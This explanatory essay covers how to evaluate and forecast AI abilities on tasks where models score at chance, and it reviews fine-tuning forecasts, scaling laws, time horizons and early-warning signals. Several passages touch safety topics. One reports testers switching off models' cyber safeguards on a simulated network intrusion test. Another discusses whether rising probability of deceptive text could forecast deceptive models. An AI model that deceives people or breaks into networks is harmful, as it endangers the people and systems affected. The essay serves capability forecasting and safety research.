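A better prompt can raise a score above chance without any change to the model. BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 BIG-Bench tasks on which no reported model had beaten the average human rater. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) notes that GPT-3 and PaLM both fell short when researchers asked for the answers directly. Suzgun and colleagues (2022) used chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and performance rose on several tasks whose scaling curves had been flat.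 *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduced a harder replacement, reports that the latest models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard.

A prompting method may start to help only above a certain model scale. Wei and colleagues noted that chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOPs or more. A tester who saw no gain on a small model could therefore have wrongly ruled the method out for larger ones.

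Fine-tuning can make scores rise above chance at a much smaller scale. GPT-3 scored clearly above zero on four- and five-digit addition only at its largest size. When researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps, the technique began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters and about 1/3,500 of GPT-3's training compute. This doesn't prove that the small model could already add, because fine-tuning on sums can teach arithmetic as well as reveal an existing ability.

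Training data matters too. On the 14 BIG-Bench tasks where PaLM 62B beat chance but the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, the larger models may really have lacked the ability, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the tasks needed a still larger model. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's broader training data and its digit-by-digit encoding of numbers may have helped. They also cite an experiment in which an extra stage of pretraining, which used little compute and a different objective, raised performance on several BIG-Bench tasks that had seemed to require more scale.

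### Tools, budgets and refusals

Several recent FrontierMath results show how much the test set-up affects scores. In 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems when prompted to use Python, while the same model scored only 11% on Epoch's own test software, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch's software also lets models run Python, so the gap probably comes from other differences between the two tests.

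A larger token budget made less difference. GPT-5 scored 25% with a limit of 100,000 tokens per problem and 29% with ten times as many. It exceeded the smaller limit on only 3% of problems, so part of the four-point gain was probably luck.

Web search reduced the number of unsolved problems more than repeated attempts did. In Epoch AI's count of problems ever solved, 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other system had. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 such problems in 16 runs. Epoch thinks search helped because some of the problems require adapting obscure results.

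Technical faults can also lower a model's score. GPT-5.2 Pro kept timing out in Epoch AI's software, so Epoch ran it by hand on the ChatGPT website. Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved 15 of the 48 hardest problems, including four that no model had solved before. A tester who counted the timeouts as failures could have recorded those four as still unsolved. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's score likewise depended heavily on an adapter that kept its reasoning between moves.

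Most graders also score a refusal as zero, even if the model could have done the task. AISI avoided this problem on Zero Energy by switching off the models' cyber safeguards.

### Answers that greedy decoding never shows

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a decoding method chooses among them. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Suppose a model gives the right one-word answer a probability of 45% and a wrong one 55%. It will succeed on about 45% of attempts if the tester samples from these probabilities, but on none with greedy decoding. Repeating the greedy test a hundred times adds little evidence, because the model gives the same answer each time.

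*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that some success rates rose sharply with model size under repeated sampling, but that the rise almost disappeared under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate improvement. If a model gave the right answer in 55% of samples, greedy decoding would turn that into a perfect score, so a small improvement can look like a jump, as it can in multiple-choice scoring.

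### Rises without new ability

A model can seem to lift a task off the floor when it has only remembered a leaked answer. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Someone monitoring the floor set might have counted all 31 as new abilities.

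OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what models from three companies had memorized about each task, over 15 turns. All of them could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some tasks. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used a second model to check for this. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks affected, so it is unclear how much memorization raised scores.

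Wrong answer keys can help detect this kind of learning, because there is little reason for a model to agree with them unless it has seen them or adapted to the benchmark's quirks. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model that rates other models' answers) agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Leaked data or too much tuning to the benchmark could explain the difference.

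Another test is possible when a developer has only some of the answers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the lower three tiers, while Epoch withholds the other 53. If OpenAI's solutions had leaked into training, its models should do better on the 237. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on those problems and 42% on the other 53. On Tier 4, it scored lower on the shared problems (25%) than on the others (55%). Neither difference was statistically significant. But with only 53 problems in the smaller group, the first comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points, so it could have missed a modest leak.

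Shortcuts can raise scores in the same way. Some answer keys that Land and Bikel examined favoured a response for its format even when the alternative was better. A model that learned this preference would score higher without getting better at judging answers.

Correcting a benchmark can also make models appear to improve when they haven't. If GPT-5.2 had answered the repaired questions from Humanity's Last Exam in both their original and corrected forms, its score would have risen from 14% to 52%. Anyone who compares a new model's score on the corrected version with an old model's score on the original will therefore mistake the effect of the corrections for an improvement in the models.

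### Checks before a result counts

For a task whose answer people know, an expert can test several possible causes of a zero at once by attempting it with the same tools and submission format as the model. If the grader accepts the expert's solution, the task is possible, but the grader may still reject other correct solutions. Some tests in SWE-bench did this even though the original fixes passed them, so the tester should also submit a correct solution written independently.

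| Possible cause of a zero | Check |
|---|---|
| Faulty question or grader | Submit two correct solutions that differ in form |
| Poor prompt | Try several phrasings, and let the model reason before answering |
| Missing tools | Add web search and the ability to run code |
| Small budget | Count the attempts that reached a limit, then raise it |
| Refusal | Read the outputs and, where possible, rerun the task with safeguards off |
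| Greedy decoding | Sample many answers |

An open problem has no known solution to submit, but a proof checker can replace the answer key. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 open problems, written in the formal language Lean, that AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. Someone still has to check that each formal statement matches the original question. Once a proof is public, later models may have seen it in training.

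When a model is the first to succeed at a task, the tester should read its work for signs that it memorized the answer or took a shortcut, then try a fresh version of the task with different numbers or names. If the new model also had better tools or a larger budget, the tester should give the older models the same, because a change in the set-up can otherwise look like an advance in the model.

An open mathematics problem shows why this last check matters. In March 2026, two people got the first AI solution to it from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Epoch then tested other models on the problem in its own software, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and the standard version of GPT-5.4 could all solve it at least some of the time.

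## Predicting when a task will leave the floor

Once the checks have ruled out a faulty task or a poor set-up, a score at chance means that the model can't yet do the task. Snell and colleagues asked how much better a model would have to be to succeed, in a strict form where the forecaster must predict the point at which models start to succeed using only models that still score at chance. In 2024, they knew of no existing method that could do this. Prediction is much easier once a few models score above chance, because a forecaster can extend the trend in their scores.

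### Fine-tuning weak models

"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" bases its predictions on the finding that fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models score above chance, as it did for addition in LaMDA. With more training examples, even weaker models can do so.

Snell and colleagues measure a model's strength by its pretraining loss, L, and describe the scores on a task with a bent line:

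score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score at the floor, E is the loss at which the onset comes, and A is the slope after it. They then describe how E changes with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

Here k, α and C are constants fitted to the data. To predict the onset for a model without fine-tuning, the forecaster sets D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The table shows an invented case with k = 0.02, α = 1.5 and C = 1.8.

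| Examples | Loss at onset (nats) |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.30 |
| 500 | 2.11 |
| 50 | 1.95 |
| 5, in the prompt | 1.84 |

Suppose the best available model has a loss of 2.0 and scores at chance both with five examples in its prompt and after fine-tuning on 50. The forecaster can still measure where the onset falls after fine-tuning on 500 examples, 5,000 and several amounts in between, then extend the curve down to five. The smallest training sets that still produce an onset matter most because they are closest to the five-example case being predicted.

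Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, using copies saved at intervals during training. They fitted the curve to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The prediction fell within 0.1 nats of the true onset on all four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical.

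The test was slightly easier than intended on GSM8K because three of the small model's copies had already passed the onset that the researchers later calculated. But these copies scored below 3%, and always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%. The prediction still worked without them.

To find out how early the method works, Snell and colleagues removed the strongest of the small copies and repeated the forecast. The table shows the ratio of the compute needed to reach the onset to the compute used for the best model in the earliest successful forecast. The last column converts this ratio into time, assuming that the compute of large training runs doubles every nine months. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites this rate from earlier research.

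| Benchmark | Compute ratio | Approximate lead time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 | 19 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9 | 18 months |
| CoLA | 2.3 | 11 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 | 8 months |

These lead times would be much shorter at the recent pace of progress. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before, and at that rate even a 19-month lead time would shrink to less than three months. The ratios also slightly overstate how well the method works, because one GSM8K forecast failed even though an earlier one, based on weaker models, had succeeded.

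The same approach correctly predicted which of two training datasets would lift models above chance on MMLU sooner. A developer could use it to compare datasets without training a large model on each.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for one task that was still at the floor, a set of difficult programming problems called APPS. Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored 0.04% on it with 7 or 13 billion parameters and 0.16% with 70 billion. Fine-tuning moved the onset on this task too. The fitted curve put the onset for ordinary prompting about 0.15 nats beyond the largest model, or at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast, because doing so would require a larger model trained on the same data as LLaMA 2.

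The APPS forecast also shows that 0.1 nats is a wide margin. If 0.15 nats separates 70 billion parameters from 325 billion, an error of 0.1 nats in that range would mean more than a twofold difference in model size.

The method needs correct answers to train on, which exist for exam questions but not for open mathematics problems. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may help less on tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to agents. They don't know why fine-tuning moves the onset. It may bring out an ability the model already has, or speed up a change that more pretraining would have caused.

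### Opposite trends in easy and hard questions

Another method is to check whether scores are changing on some groups of questions even though the average is flat. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted multiple-choice questions by how well small models did on them. As models grew, scores on the hard questions first got worse and then improved. Scores on the easy questions improved, got worse, and then improved again.

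These trends can cancel out. If the score on the easy half rises from 40% to 46% while the score on the hard half falls from 10% to 4%, the average stays at 25%. The average starts to climb only when both halves improve.

One hard question from MMLU asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Small models gave it an average probability of 18% and gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't" in the question. A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation can therefore do worse than one that guesses.

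To forecast accuracy, Wu and Lo divide the questions into three groups by difficulty and score each answer by the right option's share of the probability. They fit one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, then extend both. They average the two curves to get an overall forecast and convert it into accuracy using the relationship between score and accuracy in the weaker models.

On MMLU, this method predicted the coming rise, while an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy missed it. On an arithmetic task, both predicted a rise, but only this method predicted its acceleration. It also did better on Persian-QA, a test of questions in Persian.

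This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu and Lo already knew the results for the larger models. They located the onset by eye and then fitted the curves to the models below it. They also chose the type of curve to match the shapes they had observed. For the easy questions they used a fifth-degree polynomial, which can swing sharply outside the range of its data. On MMLU the curve for easy questions was too high and the curve for hard ones too low, so the errors partly cancelled in the average.

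### Observational scaling laws

Most researchers can't afford to train a series of models to see at what scale performance on a task starts to rise. They can test public models, but these differ in design and training data, so the same compute produces more ability in one family than in another. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) avoid this problem by comparing models on ability instead of compute.

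They began with a table of scores for 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. They then used principal component analysis, which summarises many correlated measurements with a few numbers, to reduce each model's scores to three numbers. The first is close to an overall average and explains nearly 80% of the variation between models. The second gives more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming. All three together explain about 97% of the variation.

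The success rate p on some other task then follows the logistic curve:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three ability scores, and the other constants are specific to the task. Within each model family, S₁ rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The height and slope of that line differ between families, but Ruan and colleagues assume that a given set of scores means the same thing in all of them.

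They fitted the curve to 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama-2-7B and tested it on 30 that had used more. Four of the tasks came from BIG-Bench's list of emergent abilities: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words, and Persian-QA. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of Llama-2-7B's, because many of the weaker models could already do the arithmetic. On all four tasks, the ability scores predicted the stronger models' results much better than compute did.

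Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024, before the next models came out. The curves still predicted the results of 20 later models, including Llama 3.1 405B. In a separate test on agent tasks, the method predicted GPT-4's results from models that scored more than ten percentage points lower.

The method is limited on floor tasks, however, because its forecast depends on some models already having small successes. Ruan and colleagues describe some of the models they fitted as "only slightly above random". If every model scores zero, a curve that turns upwards at the next release fits as well as one that turns upwards ten releases later.

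Even a few successes may not be enough to predict when a task will leave the floor. Suppose two models are one unit of ability apart and have success rates of 1% and 2%. They differ by 0.70 logits, so at that rate the stronger model would need another 5.5 units to reach 50%. If the weaker model's rate is really 0.5%, the difference is 1.40 logits and the stronger model needs only 2.8 more units. On a test of 1,000 questions, the weaker model would answer ten correctly at the 1% rate and five at the 0.5% rate.

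### How the method has held up

To predict a date, a forecaster must also predict the ability scores of future models. Pimpale and colleagues compared several methods on 38 models, fitting each to the older models and testing its predictions on the newer ones. For the best models of each period, the most accurate method predicted the first ability score from the release date, then the benchmark score from that ability score. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the benchmark score directly from the date.

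They then forecast performance for January 2026, measuring ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected agents with the best available tools and prompts to solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems that OpenAI later audited. The record in February 2026 was 80.9%.

The forecast was therefore about six points too high, although Pimpale and colleagues had worried that it would be too low because models were learning to reason for longer. Part of the error probably arose because their curve assumed that scores could reach 100%, while faulty tasks in the benchmark put the practical limit at about 84%. The forecast, made in early 2025, was still impressively close, but the benchmark was not a floor task.

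A much larger test shows when the relationship between compute and performance shifts. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for about 7,000 versions of models and estimated, for each amount of pretraining compute, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to one period also fit the next, and the share of models above the curve was within two percentage points of the expected share. On difficult mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve, so the same compute yielded more ability in each period.

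A forecaster who had calculated the compute needed for a mathematics task would thus have expected the task to leave the floor later than it did. Zhang and colleagues also compared old and new models only where their compute overlapped, so their results provide little evidence about larger models.

It is also unclear how many kinds of ability the method measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) repeated the analysis with five components. Only the first, which explained 76% of the variation, behaved like an ability that grows with model size. An alternative model of ability had a lower error on 12 of 19 held-out tasks. If a floor task depends on a skill that barely affects the other benchmarks, a general ability score may be a poor predictor of when the task will leave the floor.

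*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents BenchPress, a method for filling in missing results in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. It uses all of a model's known scores, so it works best when similar models are already in the table. The paper recommends observational scaling laws instead for predicting a stronger model's scores from weaker models alone.

### GPT-4's coding score

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one of the longest-range forecasts, in which OpenAI researchers predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. They recorded the prediction before training finished, so they couldn't adjust it to fit the result.

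Like PassUntil, the forecast relied on a power law in the logarithm of the success rate, but it used training compute instead of the number of parameters. The researchers left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. But the fit used only problems that every model had solved at least once in many attempts, which ruled out any true floor tasks. Excluding the problems that were hardest to measure let the forecast cover a thousandfold increase in compute, about 230 times the best ratio that Snell and colleagues achieved from models at chance.

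OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was the Hindsight Neglect task, where a model reads about a bet and must judge whether it was a good decision given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse at this, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster who extended the earlier results would have predicted a further decline.

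### What a smooth trend can warn of

Some AI safety researchers have argued that people could use smooth measures to predict dangerous abilities before they appear. They worry about a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in ability that existing safety methods can't handle. On seven BIG-Bench tasks where performance turned sharply upwards, the log-likelihood of the right answer had been rising smoothly. So if successive models give increasing probability to text that shows deception, that may be a sign that later models will deceive people.

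The argument is about whether a behaviour will appear, not when. A smooth line doesn't show where the score will jump. That point depends on details of the evaluation, such as what counts as success, how long the answer is and how much the model's results vary between questions.

For example, suppose a model answers correctly when its score for the right answer exceeds its score for the best wrong one, and that the average gap between them grows by one unit with each tenfold increase in scale. If the gap varies between questions with a standard deviation of one unit, accuracy passes 5% when the average gap is −1.6 and takes 3.3 more tenfold increases to reach 95%. With a standard deviation of three units, accuracy passes 5% when the average gap is −4.9 and takes almost ten more to reach 95%. The average gap grows at the same rate in both cases, but accuracy passes 5% more than three tenfold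 increases earlier in the second.

Critics also object that the argument looks only at tasks that jumped. If log-likelihood rises just as smoothly on tasks that stay at the floor, forecasters can't use it to tell which tasks are about to leave. The probabilities of right and wrong answers can rise together for a long time, as LaMDA's results showed. Deception is also harder to measure this way than arithmetic, because it has no single right answer whose probability a tester could follow.

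Both sides could settle much of this by experiment. Someone who knows how the test works but has seen only the small models' results can try to predict the large models' scores. The forecast for GPT-4 was an experiment of this kind, but it used problems that smaller models could already solve.

### A warning from inside the model

A warning system should be judged on both its lead time and its false-alarm rate. Lead time is how long before the event the system gives an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases without an event in which it gives one anyway. A system can easily do well on one measure alone, either by giving an alarm at the start of every training run, which maximizes lead time, or by never giving one, which avoids false alarms.

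In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) measured both for induction, the copying of repeated text. Induction depends on two parts of the model, a previous-token head and an induction head. If the text contains "Maria Lopez" and later "Maria", the previous-token head marks "Lopez" as the word that followed "Maria". The induction head can then find the word with that mark and copy it. The previous-token head usually forms first, so Howe used it as a precursor.

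Howe trained 30 small two-layer models on an artificial language with repeated passages. The models differed only in their random seed. An alarm went off when the previous-token head reached a set strength. It was meant to signal that the model would soon become much better at predicting repeated text.

| Warning signal | Rank correlation with onset | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
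| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |

Both signals ranked the runs equally well by when the ability would appear, but the loss gave almost no warning. In at least one run, its alarm came 25 steps too late, even though Howe chose the loss threshold that worked best in hindsight. A high correlation alone therefore doesn't make a signal useful for forecasting, because a signal that only detects events as they happen can still rank them perfectly.

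The 975 steps were about 15% of the time to onset. Howe used half of the runs to turn the alarm into a predicted range for the onset, 300 steps wide, and the onset fell within that range in all 15 of the other runs. This improved on a simple guess only modestly in absolute terms, because all 30 onsets came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The rule, which Howe had fixed before training the additional models, also worked in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 out of 10 with a new artificial language.

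### Testing for false alarms

Howe measured false alarms using 15 runs in which the ability would never appear. In ten, the training text contained no repeated passages, so copying had no benefit. The other five used single-layer models, which can't form the two-part mechanism. The precursor gave no false alarms in any of the runs.

This test was too easy, because a previous-token head wouldn't have helped models in the runs without repetition, and they never formed one. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous word helped to predict the next one even when nothing was repeated. The precursor gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction still couldn't form.

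A combined rule gave an alarm only when the previous-token head was strong and the model was also starting to predict repeated text slightly better. It gave no false alarms in the same ten runs. Where the ability did appear, the rule ranked ten onsets in the correct order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. It gave no false alarms across all 33 runs in which Howe had blocked the ability, but that is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 9%, by the same formula that gives the bound after a run of failures.

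The fixed lead of 975 steps also failed when the pace of training changed. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, made the gap between alarm and onset 2.3 times as long. But across 80 runs, the alarm came at a similar fraction of the way to the onset, typically about 84%. An alarm at step 10,000 would therefore predict an onset at about step 11,900. Howe set a range around such predictions in advance, and the onset fell within it in all five runs of a new test.

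Evidence from larger models is limited. In three families of public models with up to about a billion parameters, the previous-token head formed before the ability to copy repeated text. One OLMo-2 model had formed the head after a billion training tokens but couldn't yet do this. However, all five series of Pythia models that Howe checked gained the ability at about the same point in training, so Howe couldn't tell from them whether the head predicts differences between runs.

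This method is hard to use on a floor task mainly because researchers must already know which mechanism to look for. They understand induction unusually well, but they don't know the precursors of most abilities that worry them. Developers also rarely train a frontier model more than once, let alone repeat the run with an ability blocked. In Howe's earlier experiments on grokking in arithmetic, no warning signal kept false alarms below 5%, because models that would never generalise showed more apparent progress than those that were about to.

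### Choosing a method

These methods measure their reach in different units, and a long reach in one isn't necessarily a long time in another.

| Method | What it needs | How far ahead it predicted | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Correct answers for training and many saved copies of a model | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Four language benchmarks |
| Separating easy and hard questions | Probabilities for each option from many weak models | From below the onset to well above it, in hindsight | Three multiple-choice tasks |
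| Observational scaling laws | Scores from dozens of models, with some above chance | From models no larger in compute than Llama-2-7B to Llama 3.1 405B | Four BIG-Bench tasks and two agent benchmarks |
| Power law in success rates | At least one success per problem from every model | 1,000 times the compute | Most HumanEval problems |
| Internal precursor | A known mechanism and access to the model during training | About the last sixth of the time to onset | Induction in small models |

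If a floor task has plenty of worked solutions, a developer could start with fine-tuning, which needs no successes from the original model. If a large number of attempts produces even a few successes, the developer could use the power law, which may allow predictions much further ahead. For an ability with a known mechanism, the developer could watch for a precursor during training as a last warning, while they can still pause the run.

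None of the methods would have been easy to use on Zero Energy, the simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into and GPT-6 Astra broke into every time. Testers had no worked solutions for fine-tuning, no answer options whose probabilities they could compare, no recorded successes by earlier models, and no known precursor of the ability inside those models. AISI could have used scores on other cybersecurity tests to estimate how fast models were improving, but not how much they had to improve to break into this network.

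## Whether floor tasks forecast better than average scores

The case for watching floor tasks is that they can supply what average scores left out on Zero Energy, namely how far models still had to go. It rests on four premises:

1. Average scores miss some of the changes that matter.
2. Tasks leave the floor before wider gains in ability arrive.
3. They do so early enough for someone to act.
4. False alarms are rare enough, or cheap enough, to tolerate.

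Each premise can fail separately. For example, if performance on a floor task first rises above chance on the same day that everything else improves, tracking that task gives no advance warning, even if average scores did not show the change.

### Forecasting averages and single tasks

Average scores are much easier to forecast than scores on single tasks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 small language models and fitted a curve to the average share of questions that a model gets wrong:

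average error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here L is the model's loss on web text, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. The curve was fitted to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, then used to predict the results of a model with 6.9 billion. That model took about 20 times as much compute as all the models in the fit combined. The table shows how far off the predictions were, as a percentage of the true error, for three collections of training text.

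| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

If a model gets 40% of questions wrong, a predicted error rate that is off by 80% in relative terms would be either 72% or 8%. A forecaster could therefore predict the average score almost exactly and still be badly wrong about HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage.

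This supports the first premise, although the study left out most floor tasks. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one model with about 154 million parameters scored ten points or more above chance. They report that adding tasks near chance, such as MMLU, did not invalidate the results. This is expected because a task whose score stays flat only adds a constant to the average. The forecast can stay accurate until scores on those tasks start to change, which is when a warning would be most useful.

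The accuracy also depended on including a fairly large model in the fit. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.6%.

Average scores help a lot in predicting scores on tests that aren't part of the average. Pimpale and colleagues tried to predict scores on each of six benchmarks from a single number. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points when that number was the main component of a model's scores on the other benchmarks, which is close to an overall average. It was 10.2 points with training compute and 14.6 with release date. So most progress shows up on many tests at once, and the first premise concerns the progress that doesn't.

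Their forecast for agents on SWE-bench Verified was also fairly close, with an error of six points, but the choice of set-up made a much larger difference. They expected agents with a simple set-up to solve 54% of the tasks and agents with the best tools and prompts to solve 87% (the same paper gives 55% and 85% elsewhere).

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the researchers' simple tools and 62.2% with the best public ones. A forecaster who predicted the trend perfectly but assumed the wrong tools could have been off by almost 30 points.

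A forecast can succeed partly because little changed between the period it was based on and the period it predicted. When Zhang and colleagues checked their compute-based curves against later models, the share of models above the curve differed from the intended 2% by an average of 2.2 percentage points. A forecast that ignored compute and used one constant for each benchmark was off by only 3.6 points.

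### Capability indices

An index can follow progress for longer than a single benchmark, because new tests can replace those that models have mastered. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the logistic curve to give each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. It can therefore place old and new models on one scale even if they share no benchmark, as long as results from other models connect the benchmarks they were tested on.

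Epoch AI found that its index and several other measures began rising faster in 2024, around when the first reasoning models appeared. It warned that the speed-up might not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, since most of the suitable benchmarks covered programming and mathematics.

An average over companies can hide as much as an average over tasks. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist separated the index by developer and found that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Someone tracking only the industry's best score would have seen OpenAI's acceleration but missed Anthropic's delay.

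The cause of the second acceleration is disputed. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. nostalgebraist suggests Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The two explanations lead to different forecasts because a new training method might raise the pace only once, while AI that speeds up research could keep raising it.

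A change of pace also takes time to show up in an index. Suppose an index has been rising by one point a month, with individual models scattered around the trend with a standard deviation of two points. The pace then doubles. A model released two and a half months later would be only 2.5 points above the old trend, which luck could easily explain. The next model, released at five months, would be five points above it, and only then could the forecaster be fairly sure that the pace had changed.

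### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, like AISI's for cyberattacks, expresses ability as a length of time. Testers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, t, and fit a model's success rates to

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that it is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

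Measuring a horizon requires tasks that the model usually fails, and these are running out. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that only 19 of METR's earlier tasks would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time, including four reliably, which left five at the floor. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would take 13 months to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end.

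Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to use such a measurement. In January 2026, Cotra extended the trend and predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, a single noisy result for Opus 4.6 came in above the trend. The forecast then seemed much too low, and Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours. The horizon reported in November was 27 hours, much closer to the original forecast, though the comparison is rough because the tasks had changed by then.

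Steady improvement can also look uneven when ability is measured by how long tasks take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. As in the earlier example, these tasks span a narrow range of difficulty, so the horizon jumps as models improve through that range.

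The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, the date on which a model passes any given horizon would then be uncertain by more than four months each way.

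Horizons on test tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons derived from Epoch's index with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the derived horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Floor tasks don't avoid this problem, because they usually come from the same kinds of benchmark.

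### How much one attempt reveals

There is a statistical objection to relying on floor tasks, which is that a task a model almost always fails reveals very little about its ability. Under the logistic curve, a small rise in ability changes the success rate by a × p(1 − p) per unit, where a is the slope. The outcome of one attempt has a variance of p(1 − p). Statisticians measure the information in an attempt by squaring the first quantity and dividing by the second, which gives

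information = a²p(1 − p)

An attempt at a task with a 50% success rate provides 0.25a² of information about ability, where a is the task's slope, about 25 times the 0.0099a² provided at a 1% success rate. The standard error of an ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information. With a slope of 1, a hundred attempts therefore give a standard error of about 0.2 logits on the 50% task and about 1.0 on the 1% task. Reducing the error to 0.2 on the harder task would take about 2,500 attempts.

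Guessing makes this worse. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share q of the questions, where q follows the logistic curve, and guesses the rest with chance c of being right. The information becomes

a²(1 − c)q²(1 − q)/(c + (1 − c)q)

The table shows how many attempts give as much information as one attempt at a written-answer task with a 50% success rate.

| Share of answers the model knows | Written answers | Four options |
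|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 12 |
| 5% | 5.3 | 40 |
| 1% | 25 | 870 |

Forecasters who want to know how fast general ability is rising should use tasks of medium difficulty. Most of the change in an average score already comes from those tasks, so forecasters can use the average without selecting them.

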